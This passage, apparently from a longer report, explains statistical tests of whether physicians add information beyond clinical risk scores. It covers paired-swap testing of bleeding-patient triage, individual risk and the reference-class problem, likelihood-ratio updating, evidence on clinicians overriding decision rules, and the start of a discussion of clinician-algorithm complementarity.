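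Suppose a second, equally inconsistent expert ignores *U* and considers only whether *X* is positive or negative. Her average squared error is also 2.67, although she has nothing to add to the algorithm. Comparing the two experts' accuracy would not show which of them was worth consulting.

### The null hypothesis

ExpertTest starts from the assumption that the physician adds nothing, and then measures how badly the data fit that assumption. Formally, the null hypothesis is

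*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*,

where *Y* is the patient's outcome, *Ŷ* is the physician's decision and *X* is the set of inputs. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once we know a patient's inputs, learning whether the physician admitted the patient tells us nothing more about how the patient will fare.

The null hypothesis is true if physicians use only the inputs, however well or badly they combine them, or if they also respond to facts that have no bearing on the outcome, such as how busy the ward is. If the data contradict the null hypothesis, physicians' decisions must reflect something relevant that isn't among the inputs, and no algorithm limited to those inputs could fully replace the physicians.

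If the data fit the null hypothesis, the physicians may still know something that the test was too weak to detect. In one simulation by Alur and colleagues, an expert saw 150 pairs of cases with identical inputs and had to work out which case in each pair had the outcome. When the expert was right 60% of the time, the test detected the expertise in about 80% of runs. With only 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to do as well.

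### Swapping decisions within pairs

The test has five steps:

1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, using each patient only once.
2. Count the errors in the physicians' decisions, where an error means sending home a patient who has an adverse outcome or admitting one who does not.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions but leave their outcomes alone.
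4. Count the errors in the shuffled data. Repeat the shuffling many times; for the bleeding patients, the researchers did it 1,000 times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did at least as well as the real ones, settling ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

Under the null hypothesis, the physician used no relevant information beyond the recorded inputs. Swapping decisions between two patients with the same inputs is then fair, because either patient could equally well have received either decision. The shuffled data should therefore contain about as many errors as the real data. If they nearly always contain more, the physicians matched decisions to patients better than they could have using the inputs alone.

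The method doesn't require anyone to model how physicians think or to know what they noticed. When the researchers ran it on 100 simulated datasets from the example with *X* and *U*, it detected the expert's hidden information in 94 of them. When they also paired cases on *U*, so that nothing was hidden, the test raised a false alarm in only 3% of runs.

### One pair by hand

Two hypothetical men have each passed a black stool and have a fast pulse, and neither has anything else that adds points. Their inputs are identical, and both score 2. The physician learns that the first man takes a blood thinner and admits him, and a specialist treats his bleeding ulcer the next day. The physician sends the second man home, and he is well a month later.

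The physician made no errors with this pair. Swapping the two decisions would create two errors, because the first man would go home with a bleeding ulcer and the second would take up a bed he didn't need. The table gives the four possible results when a physician admits one patient in a pair and sends the other home.

| Adverse outcome in admitted patient | Adverse outcome in patient sent home | Errors before swap | Errors after swap |
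|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | 1 | 1 |

A pair is informative only if the physician's decisions and the patients' outcomes both differ, because otherwise swapping the decisions changes nothing. One informative pair is weak evidence, since a physician who tossed a coin to decide which man to admit would be right half the time.

### Results for the bleeding patients

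Alur and colleagues paired patients on the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, starting with the closest matches.

| Pairs | Pairs that do not match exactly | Swaps that raise the error | Swaps that lower the error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 1 | .061 |
| 250 | 0 | 12 | 1 | .003 |
| 500 | 0 | 21 | 2 | below .001 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 42 | 2 | below .001 |
| 1,808 | 265 | 66 | 4 | below .001 |

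Only 23 of the 500 pairs could affect the number of errors, partly because physicians admitted 86% of patients and so often admitted both members of a pair. In 21 of those 23, the physician admitted the patient who went on to have an adverse outcome and sent home the one who did not. If the decisions had been unrelated to the outcomes, a result at least this good would be as likely as getting no more than two tails in 23 coin tosses, or about 1 in 30,000. The researchers could report only that the p-value was below .001, because 1,000 shuffles are too few to estimate a much smaller one.

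Only six of the 100 pairs were informative, and they split five to one in the physicians' favour. If each of the six were a coin flip, the physicians would do at least this well in 7 of the 64 possible outcomes. Six of those seven match the observed split, and counting each of them as half gives 4 in 64, or about 6%, close to the reported .061. The physicians did well in those six pairs, but there were too few to rule out luck.

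The result does not depend on how heavily one weighs a missed patient against a needless admission. Every swap that raises the error adds one of each, so it makes things worse whether a miss counts as twice as bad or 99 times as bad.

The last row is less reliable than the others because some of its pairs do not match. In a simulation with no hidden information, the researchers forced the test to pair all 500 cases. It wrongly detected expertise every time because many of the paired cases were too different.

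Patients who match exactly on the score's inputs may still differ in ways that a better formula could use, because the score sorts blood tests, blood pressure and pulse into bands. A man with a haemoglobin of 95 grams per litre and a man with 65 both get six points, but any physician would worry more about the second. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the exact measurements. No two patients matched perfectly, but in the 500 closest pairs, 23 swaps raised the error and 3 lowered it. This suggests the physicians were probably using more than the precise blood results.

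### From identical to indistinguishable patients

ExpertTest gives one result for all the patients together. A hospital would also want to know which patients benefit from a physician's opinion, and most of the 669 groups of patients with identical inputs are too small to show this.

Grouping patients by their total score gives larger groups. Alur and colleagues found that physicians' decisions predicted outcomes among patients with the same score, both at scores of 6 to 11 and around the threshold for sending patients home. But this test compares physicians with only one formula.

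Their 2024 extension of the test lies between these two approaches. It defines a group of patients *S* as indistinguishable if every model *f* in a chosen class satisfies

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ *α*.

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If a rule flags some patients in a group, its covariance with the outcome is the share of the group it flags times the difference between the flagged patients' risk and the whole group's risk. Suppose 40% of a group will have an adverse outcome. A rule flags half the group, and 42% of the flagged patients have the outcome. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the rule is almost useless within that group. The number *α* sets how much predictive power a model can have within a group that still counts as indistinguishable.

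The aim is to divide all patients into groups that each meet this condition, a division called a multicalibrated partition. A patient's group may provide a great deal of information about their risk, but no model in the class can do much to distinguish between the risks of patients within the same group.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem says that if a physician's decisions are related to outcomes within such a group, a simple formula that uses those decisions will beat every model in the class. For every group *k* and every model *f*,

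E[(*Y* − *γ* − *βŶ*)²] + 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² ≤ E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] + 2*α*,

where E means the average over the patients in group *k*, and the covariance is also within that group. On the left is the squared error of a straight line that predicts the outcome from the physician's decision, with *γ* and *β* chosen to fit the group as well as possible. On the right is the squared error of the model. The line's error is lower by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from the small allowance of 2*α*.

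The proof has two main steps:

1. Because the models have almost no predictive power within the group, none of them can beat a constant prediction, the group's average risk, by more than 2*α*.
2. Adding the physician's decision to that constant prediction reduces the squared error by Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² / Var(*Ŷ*), a standard result about fitting straight lines. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never more than a quarter, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)².

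For example, suppose 30 of 100 patients will have an adverse outcome. The constant prediction is 30%, with a mean squared error of 0.21. A physician admits 80 of the patients, including 29 of the 30, and sends the other 20 home. Predicting 36% for the admitted patients and 5% for those sent home lowers the error to 0.194. The covariance between admission and an adverse outcome is 0.29 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.05, so the theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 0.01, and the actual reduction is about 0.016.

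If the physician's decisions are unrelated to outcomes within a group, the best value of *β* is zero and the decisions drop out of the formula. The method therefore uses the physician's decisions only where they have been informative in the past. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, while a hospital has to estimate the groups and the covariances from a few thousand patients.

### Seven groups of bleeding patients

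For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose the class of decision trees with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether the haemoglobin points exceed 3. The questions could concern any of the nine inputs or the total score. They used 2,893 patients to build a predictor that such trees could not substantially improve, then sorted patients into seven groups by predicted risk, in steps of ten percentage points.

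They checked the groups on the other 724 patients. Physicians' decisions still helped predict outcomes within groups that the trees could not divide further, and helped most in the group labelled 4. In the highest-risk group, where the predicted risk was at least 90%, physicians admitted everyone, so their decisions could not distinguish between patients.

With each group's average risk as the prediction, the mean squared error across all 724 patients was 0.1442 (95% confidence interval 0.128 to 0.161). Adding the physicians' decisions lowered it only slightly, to 0.1362 (0.121 to 0.154). The intervals overlap heavily, and the researchers do not consider the improvement significant. However, such intervals can overlap even when one prediction is more accurate than another for the same patients, so an improvement of this size may still be real.

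This result is compatible with the strong result from ExpertTest. Only 44 of the 1,000 identical pairs were informative, and a physician who gets nearly all of those right will still barely change an average over all patients. An admission decision is also a crude summary of what a physician thinks, since a patient she was worried about and one she kept in as a precaution both count as admitted.

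### Two policies

For each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the physician. That gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Alur and colleagues highlight two.

| | Decisions automated | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit the highest-risk group, physicians decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
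| Physicians decide only in group 4 | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The cautious policy automatically admits the 7.6% of patients at highest risk. In this sample, it performs exactly as well as the physicians because they had admitted all of those patients. It would spare physicians some decisions and might protect a patient whom a tired physician would otherwise send home.

The other policy automates most decisions. If about 42% of the 724 patients had an adverse outcome, as in the whole cohort, the policy would avoid roughly 98 needless admissions and miss about seven more patients than the physicians did. Its sensitivity is below the guidelines' 99% target, so Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real triage.

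Its advantage over a much simpler rule is also small. In the whole cohort, admitting everyone with a score above 2, without involving a physician, had a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 57%. Because the researchers compared all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, the policies that stand out probably do so partly by chance.

In this cohort, the automation that did not reduce safety sent high-risk patients to a ward and left every discharge decision to a physician, which is the opposite of the proposed division of labour. Even for this automation, the evidence of safety is limited, because one miss among about 300 affected patients is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 2%.

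### How admission affects the recorded outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the physician's decision does not change a patient's recorded outcome, which may not be true here. An admitted patient can count as affected because a specialist treats the bleeding, whereas a patient sent home can count only by dying or returning to hospital within 30 days. Some bleeds that a specialist would treat stop on their own if left untreated. A patient with such a bleed counts as affected if admitted and unaffected if sent home, so the physician's decision appears correct either way.

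For example, suppose physicians choose at random which patients with identical inputs to admit. Suppose also that 30% of those admitted are treated, while 15% of those sent home come back or die. In informative pairs, the affected patient would then be the admitted one about 71% of the time. Across 44 such pairs, the split would be about 31 to 13, and ExpertTest would give a p-value below .01 even though the physicians knew nothing beyond those inputs.

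The real split was 42 to 2, which is much harder to explain in this way. If 30% of admitted patients had treatment, only about 2% of similar patients sent home could have had a recorded adverse outcome. About 14 of every 15 treated patients would then have got through the month at home without one. This seems unlikely, so the physicians probably did know something. But selective labels may have made their knowledge look greater than it was, and 44 pairs are too few to measure by how much.

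Gaps in the follow-up bias the results in the same direction. Alur and colleagues could see readmissions only within the same hospital system, and they counted only those for bleeding. A patient who went home, bled again and went to a different hospital would count as a correct discharge. The researchers note that the system was the dominant one in its region, which limits the problem.

Emergency physicians usually leave treatment decisions to a specialist, which answers part of the objection, but the specialist can treat only patients who are still in the hospital.

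Admission can also hide a physician's skill. The outcome leaves out transfusion, so if a physician admits a patient after correctly predicting that they will need blood, and the patient needs nothing else, the admission looks needless in the data.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined the same difficulty in a college advising programme at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of failing and advisers chose how to help them. The researchers adapted ExpertTest and identified five kinds of intervention related to students' later grades or persistence, even after accounting for facts available to an algorithm. They estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances, which fits this account.

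But an adviser is supposed to change what happens to the student, just as admission is supposed to change what happens to the patient. Schechtman and colleagues conclude that passing the statistical test is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it, and that observational data alone cannot prove it. For triage, one better test would be to have physicians write down a risk for patients whom the hospital will admit regardless. Every patient would then have the same chance of treatment, whatever the physician forecast.

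### Knowledge that may already be in the record

ExpertTest compares physicians with algorithms that use only the score's nine inputs. Those inputs don't include age, though every hospital records it. If physicians tended to send home the younger of two patients with identical inputs, the test might detect this as expertise, even though a formula with age as a tenth input could make the same choice. The same problem arises with cancer, earlier bleeds and blood thinners whenever the record lists them.

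Alur and colleagues did not repeat the test with a fuller record. Matching patients on more inputs would soon leave no matches, but they describe how to pair patients by a model's prediction instead. For instance, a hospital could pair patients to whom the machine-learning model by Shung and colleagues gives nearly the same risk. If swaps then stopped raising the error, the physicians' advantage over the points score would probably come from facts already in the record. If swaps still raised the error, physicians would be adding something to that model's prediction, perhaps from the conversation or the examination.

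Experts can also add something without outside information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the idea of indistinguishable patients to 500 chest X-rays, which three radiologists and eight algorithms had checked for a collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall, but in the 148 cases (29.6%) where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists' answers were more closely related to the truth. They had seen only the same images, so they must have been reading them in a way that the algorithms were not, though a better algorithm might learn to do the same.

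The X-ray results also illustrate that a judgement can be informative without being safe. The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. The algorithms cleared nobody, so they missed nobody. Their blanket answer would be safer for ruling out an emergency, even though it does not distinguish between patients. The study took its correct answers from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured human readers over the algorithms.

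### How much the information is worth

A small p-value is evidence that physicians add something, but not that it would improve decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose measuring the benefit directly. Someone first sets a payoff for each combination of decision and outcome. The value of the human's judgement is then

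*R*(AI prediction and human decision) − *R*(AI prediction alone),

where *R* is the highest average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with that information. The result is an upper limit, because real staff will not use the information perfectly.

In the earlier group of 100 patients, the physician sent home 20, one of whom had an adverse outcome. If each needless admission counts as 1 penalty point and each missed patient as 9, admitting all 100 patients gives 70 points. The physician's decisions give 51 points for needless admissions and 9 for the miss. Her total is 60, which is 10 points lower than admitting everyone.

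If a miss is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, following the physician gives a penalty of 51 + 99 = 150 points, and admitting everyone is better. Her judgement then does not help decide whom to admit in this group, although it is just as informative as before. The patients she would send home have a 5% risk, so a hospital with a 1% threshold cannot use her opinion to discharge them. To change its decisions, she would have to pick out patients whose risk is below 1%, which is much harder than telling which of two patients is sicker.

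## Adjusting a prediction for the individual patient

A physician who notices something that a score leaves out has to decide how much to adjust the patient's estimated risk and whether to change the plan. Both decisions depend partly on what the original estimate means. If a score puts the risk of a dangerous bleed at 1%, about one in 100 patients with the same inputs will have such a bleed. The physician cannot tell from the score whether this patient is that one.

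### What a 1% risk means for one person

Gordon Allport, who objected to predicting one delinquent's future from group statistics, would have said that this patient's chance is either 0% or 100%, and that the 1% reflects only how little her doctors know about her. Austin Bradford Hill would have replied that doctors who reject the score for this reason must also reject their own experience, since it too comes from past patients.

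The two positions are compatible because Allport was describing what determines an outcome and Hill what anyone can know beforehand. Even if the state of an ulcer already determines whether it will bleed again, nobody in the emergency department can see all the causes, and the physician has to decide that night. Recht notes that Allport wrote of the delinquent's "chances", which leaves open whether counting past cases is a useful way to estimate them. Meehl agreed with Allport that cases are unique but ended up closer to Hill's position.

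### One patient in two groups

Hill's answer leaves a problem, because every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose a 78-year-old man scores 1 on the bleeding score. In one hospital's records, 3% of patients with that score needed treatment, and so did 12% of bleeding patients over 75 (both figures are invented). If the hospital sends home anyone with a risk below 5%, it would discharge him using the 3% figure but keep him using the 12% figure.

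Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) states it formally. If a patient belongs to both *S*₁ and *S*₂, the problem arises when

Pr(outcome | *S*₁) ≠ Pr(outcome | *S*₂).

The risk could be estimated from patients who share both features, but there may be too few of them for a precise estimate. Suppose the hospital has seen only 12 people over 75 with a score of 1. If one of them needed treatment, the observed risk is 8%, but the true risk could be anywhere from nearly zero to almost 40%. Also matching on the patient's other illnesses, drugs and home address would shrink the group further, until it eventually contained only him.

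*On Individual Risk* (2014), by the statistician Philip Dawid, uses the example of a man called Sam who might die in the next 12 months. The death rate in a group of people like Sam can reasonably guide a prediction about him, but the rate depends on which of his characteristics someone chose to define the group. Dawid therefore questions whether this rate measures a risk that belongs to Sam himself.

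Medical models disagree about individuals for the same reason. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a comparison of two models that predict death in intensive care, using data on 11,320 patients. The models were about equally accurate, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But for 19.8% of patients, their predictions differed by more than 20 points. One model used 12 risk factors and the other used 13, and only three were in both.

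Stern also gives a small example in which equally good methods must disagree. Three of six patients will have a heart attack, and a method divides the six into a high-risk half that contains two of those three and a low-risk half that contains the third. Nine different divisions do this, and no patient is in the high-risk half in all nine.

Even models built from the same facts can disagree about a patient's risk. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was cancerous, and applied them to the same 100 patients. The models all started from the same six candidate predictors but differed in statistical method, in how researchers defined measurements and handled missing values, in which of three hospitals supplied the training patients, and in which patients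 happened to be sampled.

The models ranked patients well, with an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But even when each model had 10,000 training cases, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. On average, 11% of these models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common cut-off for such tumours, which was only slightly less than the 12% with 400 training cases.

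The spread would probably be smaller for a 1% risk, because estimates would have less room to vary than they did for these tumours, 37% of which were cancerous. Most of the training data were also synthetic, though modelled on real patients. But even a small spread matters if the cut-off falls inside it.

Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that hospitals should abandon such models. A model can improve a hospital's results across all its patients even when its estimate for any one of them is uncertain. But a physician shouldn't treat a 1% risk as a measurement of the patient, like a haemoglobin level. If she thinks the "real" risk is 5%, she can only mean that the outcome occurs in 5% of some group she considers more relevant.

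### Adding a fact to the risk

The standard way to add a new fact to a risk has three steps:

1. Convert the risk *p* to odds: *p* / (1 − *p*).
2. Multiply the odds by the fact's likelihood ratio, which is the share of affected patients who have the fact divided by the share of unaffected patients who have it.
3. Convert the new odds back to a risk: odds / (1 + odds).

Suppose a patient's risk of a dangerous bleed is 1% according to a score, and the physician then learns a fact that is true of 50% of patients with such a bleed and 10% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is 50% / 10%, or 5. The starting odds are 1/99, or about 0.0101, and multiplying them by 5 gives about 0.0505. The new risk is 0.0505 / 1.0505, or about 4.8%. If the hospital discharges patients with a risk below 2%, this patient no longer qualifies for discharge.

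Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 patients with a 1% risk, 100 have a dangerous bleed, and the fact is true of 50 of them. It is also true of 990 of the other 9,900. The risk among patients for whom it is true is therefore 50 in 1,040, or 4.8%. Whenever the physician does this calculation, she is choosing a new reference class, because she moves the patient from the group of 10,000 to the narrower group of 1,040.

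The remaining 8,960 patients have a risk of about 0.56%. A physician who raises the estimated risk when the answer to her question is yes should therefore lower it when the answer is no. If she only adjusts upwards, she will overestimate risk on average.

Some facts about a patient are much stronger evidence than others. *Assessing, treating and preventing community acquired pneumonia in older adults*, a survey of doctors in Ontario, cites likelihood ratios for pneumonia of up to 8.6 for abnormal breath sounds and only 1.4 for shortness of breath. If a patient's chance of pneumonia is 5%, abnormal breath sounds could raise it to about 31%, but shortness of breath would raise it only to about 7%. The doctors reported seeing both often in patients with pneumonia, but shortness of breath is weak evidence because so many people without pneumonia have it too.

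### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation goes wrong if the score already reflects the new fact in another form. For example, a physician might notice that a bleeding patient looks pale, but pallor is partly a sign of low haemoglobin, which the score includes. The table shows 5,100 invented patients.

| Haemoglobin | Affected | Affected and pale | Unaffected | Unaffected and pale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
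| Low | 80 | 48 | 500 | 250 |
| Normal | 20 | 2 | 4,500 | 250 |
| All patients | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 500 |

Among all patients, 50% of the affected and 10% of the unaffected are pale, a likelihood ratio of 5. A patient with normal haemoglobin has a risk of 20 in 4,520, or 0.4%, before her colour is considered. If she is pale, her risk is 0.8%, because 2 of the 252 pale patients with normal haemoglobin are affected. Multiplying her odds by 5 would instead give a risk of 2.2%, just above a 2% cut-off. This overestimates her risk because pallor is a warning mainly when it suggests low haemoglobin, and her blood test has already shown that hers is normal.

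To avoid the error, the physician needs the likelihood ratio among patients with the same inputs:

Pr(fact | affected, same inputs) / Pr(fact | unaffected, same inputs).

For patients with normal haemoglobin, this is 10% divided by 5.6%, or 1.8, which gives the correct risk.

Published likelihood ratios rarely take a particular score into account, so they will often be too large for adjusting that score's prediction. They can also be too small. For example, a physician who knows that a patient takes a drug that slows the heart should be much less reassured by a normal pulse, even though the drug may have little to do with bleeding in general.

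Researchers can estimate how much a fact about a patient changes the risk after allowing for the score. *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2014) did this for patients who lived in a nursing facility, were on long-term dialysis or had left hospital within the past 90 days. These patients had about three times the odds of dying within 30 days as other patients with the same predicted risk on eCURB, an electronic pneumonia score. If 2% of other patients with a given score die, about 5.8% of these patients will. That would be above the 5% risk at which the team's criteria recommend admission, although the estimate is uncertain and the figure could be anywhere from 4.4% to 7.5%.

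### Changing the risk, rejecting the score or changing the plan

Clinicians may use "override" for three different decisions. One is correcting the probability, when a physician accepts the score as a starting point but multiplies the odds to account for a relevant fact she has learned.

Sometimes a score doesn't apply to the patient, as when a system built for adults is used on a child, and the physician then has no sound starting point to adjust. A score may also predict something other than what the physician needs to know. According to *Management of acute pulmonary embolism 2019*, the Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index, a score for patients with a blood clot in the lung, predicts death within 30 days, and its developers did not primarily intend it for choosing whom to treat at home. A physician who rejects a score for either reason needs another basis for her estimate, perhaps a different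 score or a specialist's opinion.

In other cases, the physician accepts the probability but chooses a different action. The 46-year-old woman with a score of 1 lives an hour from the hospital, which makes a bleed at home more dangerous but no more likely. She would therefore benefit more from a hospital stay, so admission is worthwhile at a lower risk. Her wishes may matter too, for instance if she would accept a small extra risk to sleep in her own bed.

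Under the European guidance, clinicians should establish three separate things before sending home a patient with a clot in the lung: that the risk of serious complications is low, that the patient has no other serious illness, and that proper care will be available outside hospital. The last condition covers the patient's family and social circumstances, whether they will take the treatment, and how quickly they could get medical help.

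A physician who admits a woman because of the long drive should record a risk of 1% and the reason for admission. If the physician writes 5% to justify the admission, the next doctor may order tests for an illness that nobody suspects. Some facts affect both the risk and the plan. A patient who often forgets tablets is more likely to have another clot and less suited to treatment at home, so the physician has to decide how much of this the risk estimate already includes.

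### When to override, and how to keep score

Meehl returned to the broken leg in a 1957 article. He argued that a clinician should very seldom overrule a formula unless the situation is as clear as a broken leg, a standard that few clinical impressions meet.

To check clinicians' exceptions, as Meehl wanted, a hospital would record each override, the reason for it and what happened to the patient.

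The hospital would then have to choose a fair measure of success. Suppose a rule clears 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a dangerous bleed, and physicians keep 100 of the 1,000 in hospital anyway. If they chose those 100 at random, about one would have a dangerous bleed. If five do, the physicians have picked out a group with a 5% risk and left 900 patients with a risk of about 0.6%. If the cut-off for keeping a patient is a 2% risk, those are good overrides, even though 95 of the 100 patients turned out not to need a bed. A hospital that measured only how often an override proved correct would record a 95% failure rate.

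Small numbers can also make a physician's judgement look better than it is. If she kept 20 cleared patients in hospital at random, there would be an 18% chance that at least one had a dangerous bleed, and she might remember that patient for years. The hospital should also leave out patients whom physicians kept because of the drive home, since those decisions were not predictions of bleeding.

### What happens when clinicians depart from a rule

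Jones and colleagues compared physicians' decisions with admission criteria for 2,308 patients with pneumonia at seven emergency departments in Utah. Physicians sent home 195 patients whom the criteria would have admitted. Of these, 16.4% died within 30 days or were admitted to hospital within a week, compared with 3.9% of the 777 patients whom physicians sent home in agreement with the criteria.

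The physicians had not seen the criteria's recommendations, so these were not strictly overrides. The criteria also picked out sicker patients, so one would expect a higher failure rate among the 195 even if physicians had chosen the safest patients in that group. Still, a risk of about one in six is high for a discharge, and some physicians might have changed their minds if they had seen the recommendation.

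The study provides less evidence about the opposite disagreement, in which physicians admitted about 339 patients whom the criteria would have sent home. Nobody knows how those patients would have fared there. Jones and colleagues calculate that strict use of the criteria would have reduced failures among discharged patients from 6.4% to 3.9%, but this assumes the 339 would have done as well at home as the 777 whom physicians discharged. If physicians admitted them because they looked worse, strict use of the criteria would have been less safe than calculated.

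Physicians often have reasons of this kind. In an earlier trial of an admission rule, described by Jones and colleagues, clinicians still admitted 37% of low-risk pneumonia patients. They cited illnesses that the rule ignored, a worrying symptom or test result, or another doctor's advice. *Which patients with lower respiratory tract infections need inpatient treatment?* adds nursing needs, hospital organisation, and the preferences of patients and relatives. Some of these reasons correct the predicted risk and others change the plan, so a single override rate cannot measure how well physicians do either.

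In the HOME-PE trial, how often physicians overruled the rule depended heavily on which rule they used. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 patients with a clot in the lung to one of two rules for deciding who could go home: sPESI, a simplified version of the severity index, or Hestia, a list of 11 criteria. Physicians in both groups could overrule the result for medical or social reasons. According to HCPLive, they did so for 29% of the patients whom sPESI cleared but only 3% of those whom Hestia cleared.

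Much of that difference probably comes from what Hestia includes. *Early discharge, inpatient treatment, or ICU management for patients* notes that medical or social reasons for admission are already among its criteria, so a physician who is worried about a patient's home can record that concern within the rule instead of overruling it. The same study reports an overruling rate of about 12% for sPESI, so the rate also seems to vary between settings.

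Venous News' *HOME-PE trial clarifies which patients with acute PE can be managed* reports that sPESI initially cleared 48.4% of patients for home treatment and Hestia 39.4%, but that similar shares went home after physicians overruled some of these decisions. Another clot, major bleeding or death occurred within 30 days in 3.6% of the sPESI group and 3.8% of the Hestia group, so the two strategies were about equally safe. Physicians could overrule the rule in both groups, so the trial cannot show whether their interventions prevented any harm.

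*Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians' Radiography Decisions* (Syrowatka, 2012) analysed Canadian emergency physicians' answers about hypothetical ankle injuries. The physicians largely agreed with the rules, but they also gave moderate weight to facts that the rules leave out. Because the patients were hypothetical, nobody could check whether those facts improved the decisions.

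*Prospective multicenter evaluation of adherence to the Dutch guideline for children* followed children with fever. Clinicians didn't start antibiotics in 72 of the 187 children for whom the guideline recommended them. Severe infections were not significantly more common among children whose care departed from the guideline than among the others. This is somewhat reassuring because departures were most common among the children the guideline rated highest risk. But an analysis of 333 children could easily miss a real difference in a rare outcome.

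### Child-welfare screeners and the faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to study overrides. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

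Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff had evidently recognised many of the families whose risk the faulty scores had underestimated.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake. They overrode mistaken labels somewhat more often, but still followed most of them. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that they noticed overestimates.

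The staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether later recruits would do as well. The staff also had the advantage of hearing the call, and they could look up the family's correct history in the county's records even when the model's inputs were wrong. So in many cases they may have been using data that the model should have had. Their performance is good evidence for letting people check a model's data, but weaker evidence that people can recognise a rare fact nobody thought to record.

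### Marks of a sound override

Meehl's standard and the arithmetic of updating suggest three conditions for changing the probability a score gives. The clinician should be able to name the fact behind the change, the score's inputs should not already reflect that fact, and its effect should be known and large. The table applies these conditions to four observations about bleeding patients.

| Observation | Can the clinician name it? | Do the inputs miss it? | Is the effect known and large? |
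|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric graft in the aorta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blood thinner | Yes | Partly | Uncertain |
| Pallor with normal haemoglobin | Yes | Only partly | Probably not |
| "Looks unwell" | Not precisely | Unclear | Unknown |

The patient's starting risk determines how large the effect must be to change the decision. With a 2% cut-off, a likelihood ratio just above 2 changes the decision for a patient at 1%, while a patient at 0.2% needs a ratio above 10. A fact with a modest likelihood ratio should therefore matter for patients near the cut-off but almost never for those far below it.

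No trial has tested these conditions as a policy, and applying them strictly would discard some useful knowledge. In the bleeding cohort's informative pairs, where both patients had the same score, physicians nearly always admitted the right one, but the researchers had no record of the physicians' reasons. When a physician can't explain her unease, a small, reversible step, such as a second blood test or two more hours of observation, may be better than ignoring it or admitting the patient, and may also reveal a specific fact that she can name.

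Physicians need stronger evidence to override a score when sending a patient home than when keeping one in, because a mistaken discharge can be fatal, while an unnecessary admission takes up a bed. To lower a patient's estimated risk from 10% to below 2%, a reassuring finding would need a likelihood ratio below about 0.18, meaning it is more than five times as common among unaffected patients as among affected ones. A physician's impression that the patient looks well is unlikely to be such strong evidence, especially if it rests on a normal pulse and blood pressure that the score has already counted.

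## How clinicians and algorithms perform together

Hospitals that give clinicians a model usually hope for complementarity, where the two together do better than either would alone. This seems reasonable if the model weighs recorded facts more consistently and the clinician notices facts that nobody recorded. But decisions improve only if someone can tell, for each patient, whether to trust the model or the clinician. Knowing the signs that a clinician's override of the model is sound helps with part of this. The hospital also has to decide who sees which patients and what information they have when making a judgement.

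### Choosing between two opinions

Suppose a physician and a model each assess 200 bleeding patients. Half have a dangerous bleed and should stay, and the other half could safely go home. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Affected patients | Unaffected patients |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 85 | 15 |
| Only the physician is right | 5 | 15 |
| Only the model is right | 10 | 20 |
| Both are wrong | 0 | 50 |

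Alone, the physician catches 90 of the affected patients and clears 30 of the unaffected ones, while the model catches 95 and clears 35. The physician and the model never miss the same affected patient.

If someone could always pick the right opinion when the two disagree, the pair would catch all 100 affected patients and clear 50 unaffected ones. Choosing by coin toss would catch 92.5 and clear 32.5 on average, which is worse than using the model alone. To catch as many affected patients as the model does, the person would have to settle 10 of the 15 disagreements about these patients correctly.

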